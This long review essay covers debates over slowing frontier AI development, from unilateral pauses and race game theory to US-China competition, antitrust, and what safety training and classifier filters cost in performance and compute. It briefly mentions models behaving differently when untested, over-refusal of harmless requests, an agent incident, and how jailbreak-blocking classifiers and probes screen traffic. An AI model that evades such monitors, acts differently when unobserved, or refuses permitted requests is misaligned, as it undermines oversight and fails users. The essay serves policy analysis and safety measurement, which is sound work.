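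Altman also promised that OpenAI would admit embedded evaluators. ABC News reported that he said the company didn't have to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption to address safety. Berkowitz doubted whether the four leaders meant the same thing by "slow". None of them named a rate or a length of delay in their brief endorsements.

Others objected immediately. Sacks dared OpenAI and Anthropic to pace themselves without waiting for the government, saying their calls would otherwise look like a bid for "regulatory capture", or rules that serve the companies they are supposed to restrain. He and other technology figures argued that a slowdown would let adversaries catch up. The next day, Trump blamed "very negative forces" for raising dangers that "won't happen" (Hopkins, 2026, *Elon Musk, Sam Altman, and Dario Amodei All Asked to Be Slowed*). Some technology leaders also disliked the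 suggestion that their companies couldn't ensure safety on their own (Huamani, 2026, *Divisions emerge in the tech industry*).

### Years rather than months

Some critics accept Amodei's argument but think he asks for far too little. The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, believes making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) doubts that researchers are only a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligent AI, even if AI speeds up their work.

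If Lifland is right, no lab can do enough by itself. Amodei wrote in September that democracies can slow down only by the length of their companies' lead over authoritarian rivals, chiefly China, before those rivals pull ahead. Lifland agrees that the lead matters but says it is far shorter than the several-year slowdown he thinks is necessary. A lab may be able to accept a few weeks' delay, but that would be only a small part of such a slowdown. Lifland would therefore pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then try to negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, he would resume development as slowly as possible without losing.

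The group had set out stronger measures in August, a week after the employees' letter, in *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). The first is a temporary government-imposed pause on improving frontier models. After that, the government could require labs to spend, for example, at least 70% of their compute on serving customers and at least 25% on safety work whose code and results they publish. That would leave at most 5% for everything else, including secret work on new capabilities.

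Another of the group's options would make labs wait perhaps nine months after a model finishes training before using it for AI research. That is about twenty times as long as Anthropic's 14-day wait. The group welcomes Anthropic's wait as practice but expects it to delay the most dangerous capabilities by only weeks. In the long run, the group would prefer that outside assessors enforce a limit on risk, such as less than 1% existential risk per month. Even that limit would allow a lot of risk, because a constant 1% a month adds up to about 11% over a year.

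Häggström, a mathematician, compares AI development to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the edge of the Grand Canyon. He first took Amodei to be proposing to slow to about 50 km/h, but after reading about the 14-day wait he changed the figure to 85. He calculated that the waits would delay a lab's loss of control by only 84 days, even if six more generations of models came first and nobody made any progress during the waits. He thinks AI development should stop.

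The comparison is persuasive only if a cliff is nearby and driving slowly doesn't help the driver see it. Amodei thinks it does, because labs learn from each model how to make the next one safer. Häggström could reply that labs can learn just as much from the models they already have. That seems plausible for a year or two, given how much Amodei says there is to learn from those models.

### Whether one lab should stop alone

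If years of delay require an international agreement that doesn't exist yet, a worried lab still has to decide what to do in the meantime. In autumn 2026 the blogger Scott Alexander started a long dispute about this with his essay *Against SURA*. SURA stands for "Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness", the view that safety-minded companies should stop even if they expect others to keep racing, that worried employees should quit, and that a worried country should restrict AI by itself.

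According to Mowshowitz's summary in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* (2026), Alexander favours a global pause, which he calls Plan A, but objects to people who stake everything on it, because he thinks it will probably fail. The world would then have to rely on what he calls Plan C, in which careful labs build up a lead, use it to work on safety when AI is about to become truly dangerous, and release an aligned model just before less careful labs catch up. He thinks the world would be worse off in that situation if the most careful companies had already left the race.

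A single lab that stops development can delay the frontier by no more than its lead over its rivals. If the leading lab is three months ahead and stops for six while its rivals continue as before, it delays the frontier by at most three months, and then a rival is in front. Stephen Downes's commentary on Amodei's essay quotes an earlier statement by Anthropic that a pause by one lab would "change who the front-runner is" without producing the wider deliberation that is missing.

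The economics blogger Nicholas Decker adds in *Three Points About AI Safety* (2026) that careful companies need a lead so that they have room for burdensome precautions later, such as extra monitoring or waiting when a situation looks risky. If they paused now, he argues, trailing companies would catch up and everyone would take more risks. The AI company Mechanize sponsored the post, though Decker says his views are independent of the company. He also sees no realistic way for AI to kill everyone within the next three years, so he has less reason than Häggström to want a pause now.

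Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, answers in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026) that Plan C amounts to a race by people who believe they are the good side. He points out that their rivals can believe the same. If every lab reasons this way, every lab speeds up. In a reply quoted in Pace's *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (2026), Alexander said he had repeatedly put a mutual pause first and a pause among the most safety-minded companies second. He accepted that those companies might fail to agree on one.

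In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (2026), AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving says he thinks Alexander attacked the weakest version of a unilateral pause. In the version Irving defends, a lab stops its capability research, moves the staff to alignment and products, and resumes the research if other labs don't follow. He says a lab pausing alone can define the pause to suit its own teams, which is much easier than agreeing on a definition with competitors. In the example above, a lab that tried this for two months would still have a month's lead if nobody followed.

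Alexander's supporters might prefer a conditional promise, in which a lab agrees to stop only once others agree to stop too. Irving doubts that this is easier to get, because the lab would have to act on ambiguous evidence about what its rivals were doing, which companies seldom do.

A pause may also slow rivals more than you would expect from the simple arithmetic. Lifland and colleagues point out that if US companies slow down, Chinese companies have less capable models to learn from and less advanced methods to steal. A slowdown at one US lab presumably also slows other US labs to some extent, for the same reasons.

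Mowshowitz thinks people who build something that might kill everyone should have a "damn good reason" for not stopping. He agrees that a global pause probably won't happen, and calls this Alexander's strongest point. But he expects reasonable forms of unilateral stopping to help on balance even if the world ends up with Plan C, partly because resignations and public warnings draw attention to the danger.

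Much of the dispute is about when a careful lab should use up its lead. Waiting to do so lets the lab study more capable models, which may teach it more. But the lab then has to recognise the critical moment before it passes, and stop when the commercial rewards for continuing are greatest. A short pause now, with a promise to resume if nobody follows, risks less than permanent withdrawal or a plan to stop at the last minute. But it would contribute little towards the years Lifland wants unless it persuaded other labs or governments to join.

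### Whether careful engineering is enough

Amodei responds to those who want a delay of years by arguing that the size of the risks depends on how people build AI. "With the right choices," he wrote in November, "we can make them very small." Whether criminals can misuse a model depends on safeguards and testing, and whether people lose control of it depends on careful training, better ways to look inside models, and a willingness to hold back a suspicious one. AI can also help defend against carelessly built AI. On this view, labs need to slow down enough to do these things well, but they don't need to stop. He also says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that building AI safely was impossible.

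Mowshowitz calls this the "operational excellence theory of alignment". He accepts that careless developers can make the risks much worse, and that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems in practice. But he objects that Amodei asserts without argument that safeguards will do the same for far more capable systems.

Nick Reese, a former technology policy official at the US Department of Homeland Security, suggested to ABC News that AI companies could measure success as airlines do, by whether they run on time without crashing. Airlines show that an industry can be fast and very safe. But aviation became safe partly because investigators could study each crash and manufacturers could then change their designs. The AI industry can similarly learn from accidents as limited as the one at Hugging Face, but not from one that leaves nobody able to correct the mistake.

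To make his case, Amodei would need evidence that today's methods for finding and fixing misbehaviour continue to work as models become more capable. Labs could test this by fixing a problem in one generation of models and checking whether it stays fixed in the next, including when the models have no sign of being tested. He would also need to show that labs can do this work within the year or two he hopes to gain. If each generation brought new kinds of misbehaviour faster than researchers could explain the old ones, modest slowing would not be enough.

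Those who want a much longer slowdown have to answer Amodei's question from 2023 about what anyone would do with the time. Two years of research on today's models might produce a lot, but a tenth year might produce little if the remaining problems appear only in more capable models. They also have to show that governments can agree on a slowdown that long and verify it, because otherwise there is no way to get the time, even if they are right that safety requires it.

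## The case that competition makes even small costs hard to bear

Until governments agree on a slowdown, any delay has to come from companies that compete with one another. A month's delay could badly hurt a lab whose customers can switch to a better model in an afternoon, though it would hardly affect a lab with no rivals. On this view, how far a safeguard sets a lab back relative to its rivals matters much more than its cost as a share of the lab's budget.

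Suppose a safeguard delays each new model by 30 days. If every lab adopts it, the labs stay in the same order and each loses a month of sales. If only one lab adopts it, that lab also spends a month selling an older model against newer ones, and some of the customers it loses may not come back. In TechRadar's feature *Pacing the Frontier*, John Strand, who owns a computer security company, said that slowing down works only for someone who believes "the other guy is going to slow down too".

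President Trump and others apply this argument to countries and conclude that the United States shouldn't slow down, because China would gain. Critics of the industry apply it to companies and conclude that governments must turn voluntary promises into law, because no company can keep them on its own.

### A race between two labs

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models the argument about companies as a simple game. Two labs race to complete a fixed number of development steps, and the winner gets a prize far larger than anything it earns along the way. At each step, a lab either takes safety precautions or skips them. A lab that takes them pays a small cost and moves at normal speed. A lab that always skips them moves *s* times as fast, but with probability *p* it suffers a disaster that wipes out all its gains. For a lab that skips them half the time, the probability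 is half of *p*.

The table assumes a speed advantage of 10% (*s* = 1.1) and a prize worth 100 points to a lab that wins at normal speed. Scores are averages per step, so a lab that wins at the faster speed scores 110. Labs that tie split the prize. The table leaves out the small costs and earnings along the way.

| | Rival takes precautions | Rival skips them |
|---|---|---|
| Lab takes precautions | 50 | 0 |
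| Lab skips them | 110 × (1 − *p*) | 55 × (1 − *p*) |

Suppose the risk of disaster is 40%. If the rival takes precautions, a lab scores 50 by doing the same and 66 by skipping them. If the rival skips them, the lab scores 0 with precautions and 33 without. A lab scores higher by skipping precautions whatever its rival does, so both labs skip them and score 33, although both would have scored 50 by taking them.

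The two labs do better if both take precautions than if both skip them whenever 50 is more than 55 × (1 − *p*), which requires *p* to be above 1 − 1/*s*, or about 9%. To work out what labs will do, Han and colleagues modelled a population of players who tend to copy whoever is scoring higher. Precautions win out if their total score against both kinds of rival is higher than the total for skipping them. So 50 + 0 must be more than 110 × (1 − *p*) + 55 × (1 − *p*), which requires *p* to be above 1 − 1/(3*s*), or about 70%. At any risk between about 9% and 70%, the labs would be better off if both took precautions, but in the model they skip them.

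The same formulas give the limits for other speed advantages.

| Speed gained by skipping precautions | Precautions are better for both labs above | Labs choose precautions above |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% risk | 67% risk |
| 10% | 9% risk | 70% risk |
| 50% | 33% risk | 78% risk |
| 100% | 50% risk | 83% risk |

Reducing how much a safeguard slows labs down hardly helps in this game. If engineers cut the slowdown from 10% to 1%, labs still skip the safeguard at any risk up to 67%, because the winner takes everything and a lab that is 1% faster gets the same prize as one that is twice as fast, only later. The range of risks at which labs make the worse choice even gets slightly wider, because a safeguard that slows them so little is worth having at much lower risks. If frontier AI is like this game, labs won't adopt Karnofsky's low-burden safeguards on their own unless those safeguards have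 no effect on speed.

The scores also suggest that trust would be enough when the risk is high. With a 10% speed advantage and a risk above about 55%, a lab does better by taking precautions if it is certain its rival will too. It skips them only because it can't be certain, so inspections that let each lab check on the other might solve the problem. Below 55%, a lab gains by skipping precautions even if it is certain its rival will take them, so somebody has to punish cheating.

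Several of these results depend on harsh assumptions. In the game, a careful lab gets nothing even if its reckless rival suffers a disaster. If the careful lab could collect the whole prize in that case, the same method would put the dilemma between about 30% and 49% instead of 9% and 70%. The game also offers only two levels of safety, and its "best" outcome is the best for the labs, regardless of the effect on everyone else. Han and colleagues noted that they had left out the possibility that unsafe work lengthens the race, for instance by damaging public trust. They also treated all AI development as a single race, though it may consist of many.

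Two of their extensions matter for frontier labs. With more than two competitors, the dilemma covers more of the range, because a single reckless lab can beat all the careful ones. But if the prize is far off, everyday earnings matter more than winning, and careful labs do well. In a long race, labs can even be too careful when the risk is low enough that society would gain from faster work. The argument from competition is therefore strongest if labs believe a very large prize is close.

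People who play such games don't follow the formulas closely. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) analysed the choices of 338 people who raced in pairs. A safe choice moved a player forward one step. An unsafe choice moved the player 1.5 steps and earned more immediately, but added to the risk of a setback, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%. The 2019 formulas place 60% inside the dilemma and 90% outside it, although the two games' rules differ somewhat. The researchers found no significant difference between the 60% and 90% groups in how often players chose the unsafe option.

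Rivals' behaviour seemed to matter more. Players were more likely to make an unsafe choice just after their opponent had made one, and players who were behind took more risks than those ahead. The researchers looked for these patterns only after their main predictions had failed, and people in a short game may not behave as companies do. But if labs react the same way, a trailing lab is the most likely to drop a safeguard, and others may follow even if they think the danger is as great as before.

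### The price of a month

In most real markets, a company that comes second keeps some of its customers. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) allows for this by assuming that a head start improves a lab's chance of winning without guaranteeing it. In its model, three labs race from AI that can automate machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, and each month of lead multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by about 1.08. Each lab has a 33.3% chance of winning when all three are level, and a lab that falls a month behind the other two has a 31.7% chance.

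A drop of 1.6 percentage points barely changes who is likely to win, which fits the view that labs can tolerate modest delays. But if the prize is worth $1 trillion, that drop lowers a lab's expected winnings by about $16 billion, which could easily be more than the safeguard costs to run.

Investors may not see it that way. When Anthropic announced its 14-day wait and put off its next pre-training run, its shares were up about 8% in early trading, according to Reuters figures quoted by Parekh (2026), in *AI*. The shares had fallen below their offer price the week before, so the rise may have had other causes, but investors didn't panic.

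The labs in Gan's model have another reason to hurry: a catastrophe would destroy what all three have built, but each considers only its own losses when it adds to the danger. Gan calculates how much an extra month would have to improve safety before a lab accepted the delay. That threshold is 33 times as high for a racing lab as for the three labs acting together, mostly because of the contest for the prize.

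In the main version of the model, the racing labs finish in 18 months with a 75% chance of catastrophe. A common rule that served the labs' joint interests would extend that to 69 months and reduce the chance to 6%. If one lab slowed to that pace by itself, its rivals would slow a little too, cutting the share of their compute that goes to capability research from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe would fall to 57%. That is about a quarter of the reduction the common rule would achieve, and the lone lab would have to almost stop its own capability research to get it.

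These figures are not forecasts. Gan took the 75% chance of catastrophe from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, and set the strength of the contest so that racing labs would spend half their compute on capability research. The model can therefore show how strong competition would have to be to explain such a race, but not whether competition is that strong. If the chance of catastrophe is 25% instead, the contest accounts for an average of 44% of the gap between racing and the common rule, compared with 65%.

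Competition can also cancel some of the benefit of better safety methods. In Gan's model, if safety research became 25% more productive and the labs didn't change speed, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 63%. But each month of haste would then be less dangerous, so the labs would race harder and the chance would fall only to 66%. Better safety methods still help in this example, but the extra racing cancels about a quarter of the gain.

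Gan found a way to stop the race without capping any lab's speed. If every lab immediately published all its findings about capabilities, none could get ahead, and each would slow to the pace of the common rule. But foreign labs could read the findings too, and many people in Washington worry more about foreign labs than about competition between American companies.

### Whether China would gain

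Trump has rejected a slowdown because he thinks it would let China catch up quickly. He told reporters in September that the United States is ahead and that "whoever wins AI, wins". Leavy (2026) agreed with him in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*. Amodei shares part of the worry. He opposes a pause partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, and he wrote in September that a Chinese lead would pose "grave danger".

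How much risk a country should accept to stay ahead depends on how bad it would be to lose. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) builds on a race model by Stuart Armstrong and colleagues that represents this with a number called enmity. At an enmity of 0, a competitor is as happy for a rival to win as to win itself, so it has no reason to cut safety. At 1, it considers a rival's victory as bad as a disaster and will take large risks to avoid losing. Americans who call a Chinese victory catastrophic are in effect arguing for an enmity close to 1.

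Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, thinks Amodei asserts this danger more than he demonstrates it. Bauschard agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues. But he asks which capabilities a country has to lead in, by how much and for how long. He also asks how a slightly better model would lead to military domination when factories, energy and alliances also matter. If a lead of a few months makes little difference, the United States can take a few months for safety work. If even a short lead is decisive, it can't, but then it is relying on AI that it has had very little time to understand.

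Amodei responded that labs could coordinate on a modest slowdown while the United States kept its lead, and that progress would "still seem fast". *The Pacing of the Frontier* points out that most people who signed the employees' letter want AI to advance at least as fast as their opponents want it to, and object only to an extreme acceleration. The essay quotes Daniel Eth, who works on AI safety and compares pacing to not attaching a rocket engine to a car already going 65 miles an hour.

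This answer works only while Chinese labs haven't fully automated their research either. If one did while American labs held back, even a comfortable lead could disappear in months. So the case for modest pacing depends on good information about Chinese labs and on labs or governments being willing to speed up again if that information changes.

The effect of a slowdown also depends on how much Chinese labs learn from American ones. *America First* points to a tension between the common claims that China will overtake the United States if American labs slow down and that Chinese labs progress by copying public American models. Suppose China is 8 months behind, and American labs work at half speed for a year. If Chinese labs progress independently, the gap shrinks to 2 months. If half of their progress depends on American models, they slow to three-quarters speed and the gap shrinks to 5 months.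 If all of it does, the gap stays at 8 months. Nobody can say how long American labs could slow down and still keep their lead without knowing roughly which case is right.

According to Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, China's strategy is to catch up in chips over about ten years, accept somewhat weaker models in the meantime, and do well in applications, where its manufacturing and infrastructure give it an advantage. If so, a few weeks of extra testing in California would do little to help it. But even if China can't lead in models now, it could still take the lead if it got the chance.

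China hasn't embraced a joint slowdown, and its foreign ministry called the September appeals "fearmongering". By November, though, the White House had set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, a step that Amodei welcomed. The hotline might help the two countries avoid misreading each other's accidents, but it doesn't slow AI development in either one.

### Turning promises into law

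People who apply the argument to companies usually want the government to set the same rules for all of them. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that Amodei's concern is genuine but thinks it "takes a back seat to his commercial ambitions". Anthropic was then preparing to sell shares to the public, and Karpf notes that Amodei wasn't worried enough to delay the sale. He expects Anthropic to revise its proposals if they hinder the company.

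Karpf's best example is the embedded evaluator. Amodei had compared such evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf replied that those supervisors are there only because the government requires them, and that banks listen because they fear large fines. He also asked who would pay evaluators at a company that advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000. Evaluators on much lower salaries would probably apply for jobs at the lab, while those on similar salaries would depend on the lab's backers for their income. Karpf thinks the result would resemble the relationship between the energy company Enron and its auditor Arthur Andersen, both of which collapsed after an accounting scandal.

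He goes too far in saying that such monitoring doesn't work without government force. The METR investigators who visited OpenAI after the Hugging Face incident had no legal powers, but they published a detailed account of what the agents had done. They couldn't, however, make the company change anything. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington advocacy group, made this more limited point to Rubio-Licht (2026), in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*. She said outside testers need agreed ways of measuring, channels for reporting failures, and rules that force companies to fix what the testers find.

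Amba Kak, executive director of the research group AI Now Institute, made a similar argument about the White House commitments of 2023. She said that companies dealing with officials behind closed doors would agree only to what was "comfortable to business as usual". She expected public deliberation to raise issues that would affect their business models and that they almost certainly wouldn't volunteer to act on. Her point applies even if every company keeps its word, because they can leave the demanding measures out of their promises.

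A later model suggests a compromise between unenforced promises and rules for everyone. In *Voluntary safety pledges overcome over-regulation dilemma in AI development*, Han, Santos and colleagues used the same kind of race to compare two ways of punishing unsafe work. When an authority punished every player who skipped precautions, unsafe work fell in the dilemma zone, but so did useful fast work where the risk was low. When players could choose whether to pledge to be safe, and only those who broke a pledge were punished, unsafe work fell greatly in the dilemma zone without discouraging useful fast work. Either other players or an institution could do the punishing.

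California's SB 53 works somewhat like this, since it fines companies for breaking their own safety frameworks. But a company can avoid the fines by promising very little. In the model, a safety pledge has a fixed meaning, and players know who has made one. A law that enforces pledges therefore works best if someone other than the company decides what they must contain. A federal law would also reach only labs under American jurisdiction, so people who fear losing to China could still object.

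### Shared standards and antitrust

Companies could also try to agree on common rules. Rubio-Licht noted that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing an industry body in September to test advanced models before release. Hassabis had proposed such a body in July, modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which oversees American stockbrokers. Musk wanted labs to test one another's models, including those of three or four leading Chinese companies. OpenAI backed the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House proposal that would require labs to admit outside evaluators.

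A shared test removes much of the competitive disadvantage, because every participating lab spends time on it. Rivals also have good reason to look hard for faults in each other's models, but they would have equally good reason to exaggerate them. Few labs would want to show an unreleased model to a competitor, and if membership is voluntary, a lab that expects to fail can stay out.

Antitrust law may limit what such a body can do. American law generally forbids competitors from agreeing to fix prices or restrict output. It treats some other cooperation more leniently, under a "rule of reason" that weighs benefits against harm to competition. Gan notes that Justice Department guidance applies this rule to qualifying joint ventures and standards work. An agreement on how to test models for knowledge of biological weapons seems to fit. An agreement among three labs not to train a larger model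 before March is riskier, because a court might see it as a restriction on output.

Even milder cooperation may carry legal risk. Gan cites the law firm Crowell & Moring on possible antitrust concerns about the standards meetings planned under the September accord. Amodei wants government support for coordination partly because of antitrust risk. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the industry's request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse" and proposes a way to structure safety talks in the meantime.

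Each side has a point, because the law affects some measures far more than others. A lab can still delay its own model, admit evaluators or copy a safeguard that another lab has published, and labs can probably use common tests. But the law is an obstacle to an agreement on speed, the kind of agreement that would help most in Gan's model. Congress could remove the obstacle with a narrow exemption, or set the speed limit itself so that companies wouldn't need an agreement.

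### Questions of fact

Some of the disagreement is about values, such as how much risk is worth taking for faster medical progress. But much of it turns on facts:

- How much performance and compute do safeguards use up? If the answer is very little, and falling, competition matters mainly for measures that take time.
- Do tests and reviews hold up the next model, or can a lab carry on developing while they run? Those who think safeguards cost little need the second answer to be true of the safeguards that matter most.
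- Can AI speed up the work of understanding models as much as it speeds up the work of building them?
- Do labs keep expensive promises when their rivals haven't made any? Karpf expects them not to, while Amodei thinks they can and that others will follow.
- How many customers, employees and investors does a lab lose when it falls a few weeks behind? In a winner-takes-all market, even a tiny delay could be decisive. If customers are loyal or slow to switch, labs have more room to be careful.
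- How many months would each proposed measure add, and how does that compare with the American lead over China? The answer depends partly on how much Chinese labs rely on American models.

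## What safeguards cost in performance and computing power

Researchers can measure much of a safeguard's effect on performance and computing power by testing the same model with and without it. They compare how many problems each version solves, how often it refuses harmless requests, and how much compute it uses. The most important comparison depends on the safeguard. Safety training can make a model worse at mathematics or programming because it changes the model itself. A filter doesn't change the model, but it takes compute to run and sometimes blocks a harmless question.

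*SAVeR²* (2026), a paper about safety training, defines the safety tax on reasoning as the drop in a model's reasoning score after that training. If the score falls from 63 to 56, the tax is 7 points. If it stays the same or rises, there is no tax.

This definition attributes the whole drop to safety training, but further training on any narrow set of examples may make a model forget other things. A fairer comparison would be with a copy trained on as many harmless examples. The tax is also hard to judge without knowing how much safety improved. A model that refused every request would never give a harmful answer, but it would be useless. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of problems in safety evaluation, therefore recommends measuring safety and usefulness together, without assuming that more of one must mean less of the other.

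### Early experiments with human feedback

Askell and colleagues first studied the alignment tax in 2021, according to *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026). OpenAI found a clear case the next year in InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that it had trained to follow instructions, using people's comparisons of the model's answers to teach it which kind they preferred. People liked InstructGPT's answers better than GPT-3's, but it scored lower on some standard language tests. OpenAI recovered much of the loss by mixing some of GPT-3's original training data into the new training, presumably because this kept training the model in skills it would otherwise have lost.

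InstructGPT was a better product despite its lower scores, so a drop in test scores isn't always a commercial loss. Also in 2022, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic found that similar training lowered the scores of small models on standard tests, but not those of large models. If this held for every kind of safety training, the drop would matter less as labs built larger models.

Other researchers have been less optimistic. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) reports that Lin and colleagues found that training on human feedback made models worse at translation, reading comprehension and answering general questions. The remedy that worked best was merging models, which means combining the weights of different versions into one. The survey concludes that such remedies still leave a slight loss, and it defines the tax by saying that safety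 training will "inevitably" reduce general performance. Bai's results for large models suggest that a loss is not inevitable.

### Reasoning models

The question of whether safeguards reduce performance came up again when labs began to build reasoning models, which work through a problem at length in writing before they answer. Learning to reason made the models much better at hard problems but weakened the effects of their earlier safety training. Labs then had to restore those effects without losing the new ability.

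Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Tax*, tested how safety training affects performance. They trained three open reasoning models, all with 32 billion parameters and built on the same base model, on 1,000 harmful questions paired with safer answers. They tried two sets of answers. Those in DirectRefusal, which they created, contain a short, fixed piece of reasoning followed by a refusal. Those in SafeChain contain long reasoning before the final response.

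The researchers then asked each model 1,000 new harmful questions and used another model to judge the answers. They measured reasoning with GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, and two mathematics tests, AIME24 and MATH500. One model, s1.1-32B, averaged 63.4% on the three tests before safety training, 56.3% after SafeChain and 32.5% after DirectRefusal. The base model had averaged 40.8%, so DirectRefusal lowered the score by more than learning to reason had raised it.

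The table shows each model's GPQA score and, after the slash, the percentage of harmful questions it answered harmfully.

| Model | Before safety training | After SafeChain | After DirectRefusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| s1.1-32B | 58.6 / 60.4 | 51.5 / 30.8 | 35.4 / 0.8 |
| DeepSeek32B | 55.6 / 50.7 | 54.5 / 42.1 | 40.4 / 6.3 |
| LIMO32B | 49.5 / 29.5 | 41.4 / 30.5 | 34.8 / 1.2 |

Huang and colleagues concluded that the trade-off between reasoning and safety seems unavoidable if a developer trains for one and then the other. But the loss in reasoning performance varied widely. SafeChain lowered DeepSeek32B's score by only one point (two questions on this test) and made the model somewhat safer. It lowered LIMO32B's score by eight points without making it safer. The researchers suspect that DeepSeek32B lost so little because the SafeChain answers, which a larger DeepSeek model had written, resembled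 its own reasoning.

Some of the smaller differences may be due to chance. AIME24 has only 30 questions, and three extra mistakes on it account for almost half of s1.1-32B's average drop after SafeChain training. The SafeChain paper had reported that its data improved some reasoning scores. The losses from DirectRefusal are far too large to be due to chance, since s1.1-32B fell from 91.6% to 48.8% on the 500 questions of MATH500.

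The method was also very simple and used little computing power. Safety training on eight chips took 10 minutes with DirectRefusal and 15 with SafeChain. A frontier lab can use much more computing power, and it can train for reasoning and safety together. DeepSeek reported that it kept refining its R1 model's reasoning while training it to be more helpful and harmless, which is similar to OpenAI's remedy for InstructGPT. Huang and colleagues also did not measure how often their models refused harmless requests. One of their "harmful" questions asked for a Spanish swear word, so some of the added safety might annoy customers.

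Later papers have mostly tried to reduce the safety tax. *ThinkSafe* (2026) has the model write its own safety examples, after an instruction that steers it towards refusing. This approach fits the suspicion that unfamiliar examples harm reasoning most. The paper reports favourable trade-offs on two families of open models. *SAVeR²* starts with examples of careful reasoning, then selects moderately difficult questions and rewards the model for answers that can be checked automatically. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* lists other approaches, such as freezing the parameters that matter most for reasoning while the rest of the model learns to be safe. It also cites a finding that shorter reasoning in the safety examples gives a better trade-off, so the harm from DirectRefusal may not have come from the shortness of its examples.

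Labs can also introduce safeguards earlier, during pre-training. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) adds synthetic text to the training data and reports only a marginal effect on general ability. But most of the evidence that labs can reduce the performance and computing burden of safeguards comes from people testing their own methods, often on models much smaller than frontier models.

Even if safety training makes a released model perform much worse, it need not delay the next one, because the lab can keep a copy from before that training and use it for research. Anthropic, for example, used a "helpful-only" model, which it had not trained to avoid harm, to write training examples for its filters. Using a more capable but less safe model inside the lab avoids the loss of performance, but it creates the danger people worry about when labs use models internally. If a lab wants its researchers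 to use the safer model, the loss affects research too.

### Filters that became cheaper

Anthropic built those filters because safety training alone did not stop people from tricking its models into giving dangerous help, for instance with chemical weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the first version. The researchers write a "constitution", a list of what the model may and may not help with, and a language model turns it into thousands of examples. Two smaller models, the classifiers, learn from these. One checks the user's request, and the other checks the answer as the main model writes it and can stop it partway. The constitution also lists harmless subjects, such as school chemistry, so that the classifiers learn not to block everything that mentions a chemical.

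Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers*, the company's summary of the work, reports that a model guarded by classifiers refused over 95% of attempts to get round its safeguards in automated tests, compared with 14% for the unguarded model. Running the classifiers took 23.7% more compute. The share of ordinary requests that the model refused rose by 0.38 percentage points, an increase too small to be statistically significant in the 5,000 conversations Anthropic sampled. An earlier prototype had refused ordinary requests much more often because the researchers had put robustness first.

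Sharma and colleagues considered these costs low enough for practical use. A year later, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), also at Anthropic, wrote in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that the same costs had "limited the deployment viability" of the system. So a lab that calls a new safeguard practical may still be reluctant to run it on all of its traffic.

The 2026 paper compares a rebuilt version of the old system with three newer designs. The last column shows how many serious failures human testers found per million attempts.

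| System | Compute (old system = 100) | Live requests refused | Serious failures per million attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for request and answer | 100 | 0.073% | 19 |
| One classifier that reads both together | 150 | 0.038% | 9 |
| Small classifier first, larger one if needed | 27.8 | 0.036% | 9 |
| Probe first, larger classifier if needed | 3.5 | 0.050% | 5 |

The filter became more reliable when it read the request and answer together, because an answer can look harmless on its own. This also increased the computing power needed by half, since a larger model now had to read every answer.

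The researchers reduced the compute needed by checking traffic in two stages. A classifier that used about a third as much compute checked everything and passed roughly 10% of the traffic to the better one. A false alarm at the first stage only led to a second check, so the first classifier could be oversensitive without annoying customers. This version used 5.4 times less compute than the single classifier, though a newer classifier and better engineering would have cut compute threefold even without the two stages.

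The last design replaces the small classifier with a probe, a simple formula applied to numbers that the main model already calculates while writing its answer. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on one open model needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations for each token, which is a word or part of one. A small separate model would need about 8 billion, roughly 20,000 times as many. In a month-long trial on live traffic, the probe sent only 5.5% of exchanges to the larger classifier, which accounts for nearly all of the safeguard's remaining computation.

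Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* estimates that guarding Claude Opus 4.0 with the new system would take about 1% more compute in total. The fall from 23.7% to 1% may slightly exaggerate the progress, because the same filter adds a smaller percentage to a model that takes more compute to run, and Opus was Anthropic's most expensive line. But the paper's own comparison, which measures both systems on the same scale, still shows a 28-fold reduction.

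Anthropic reports that refusals fell from 0.38% to 0.05% of requests, but the new design accounts for only a small part of that drop, because the rebuilt old system refused just 0.073%. The final version refuses about 14 more requests in every 100,000 than the two designs before it, which Anthropic accepted in return for using an eighth of the compute.

Anthropic's new filter uses less compute and doesn't seem to let dangerous answers through more often than the old one. Testers found one serious failure in about 198,000 attempts. At the old system's failure rate, they would have found about four. A single failure is too few to show exactly how much better the new system is.

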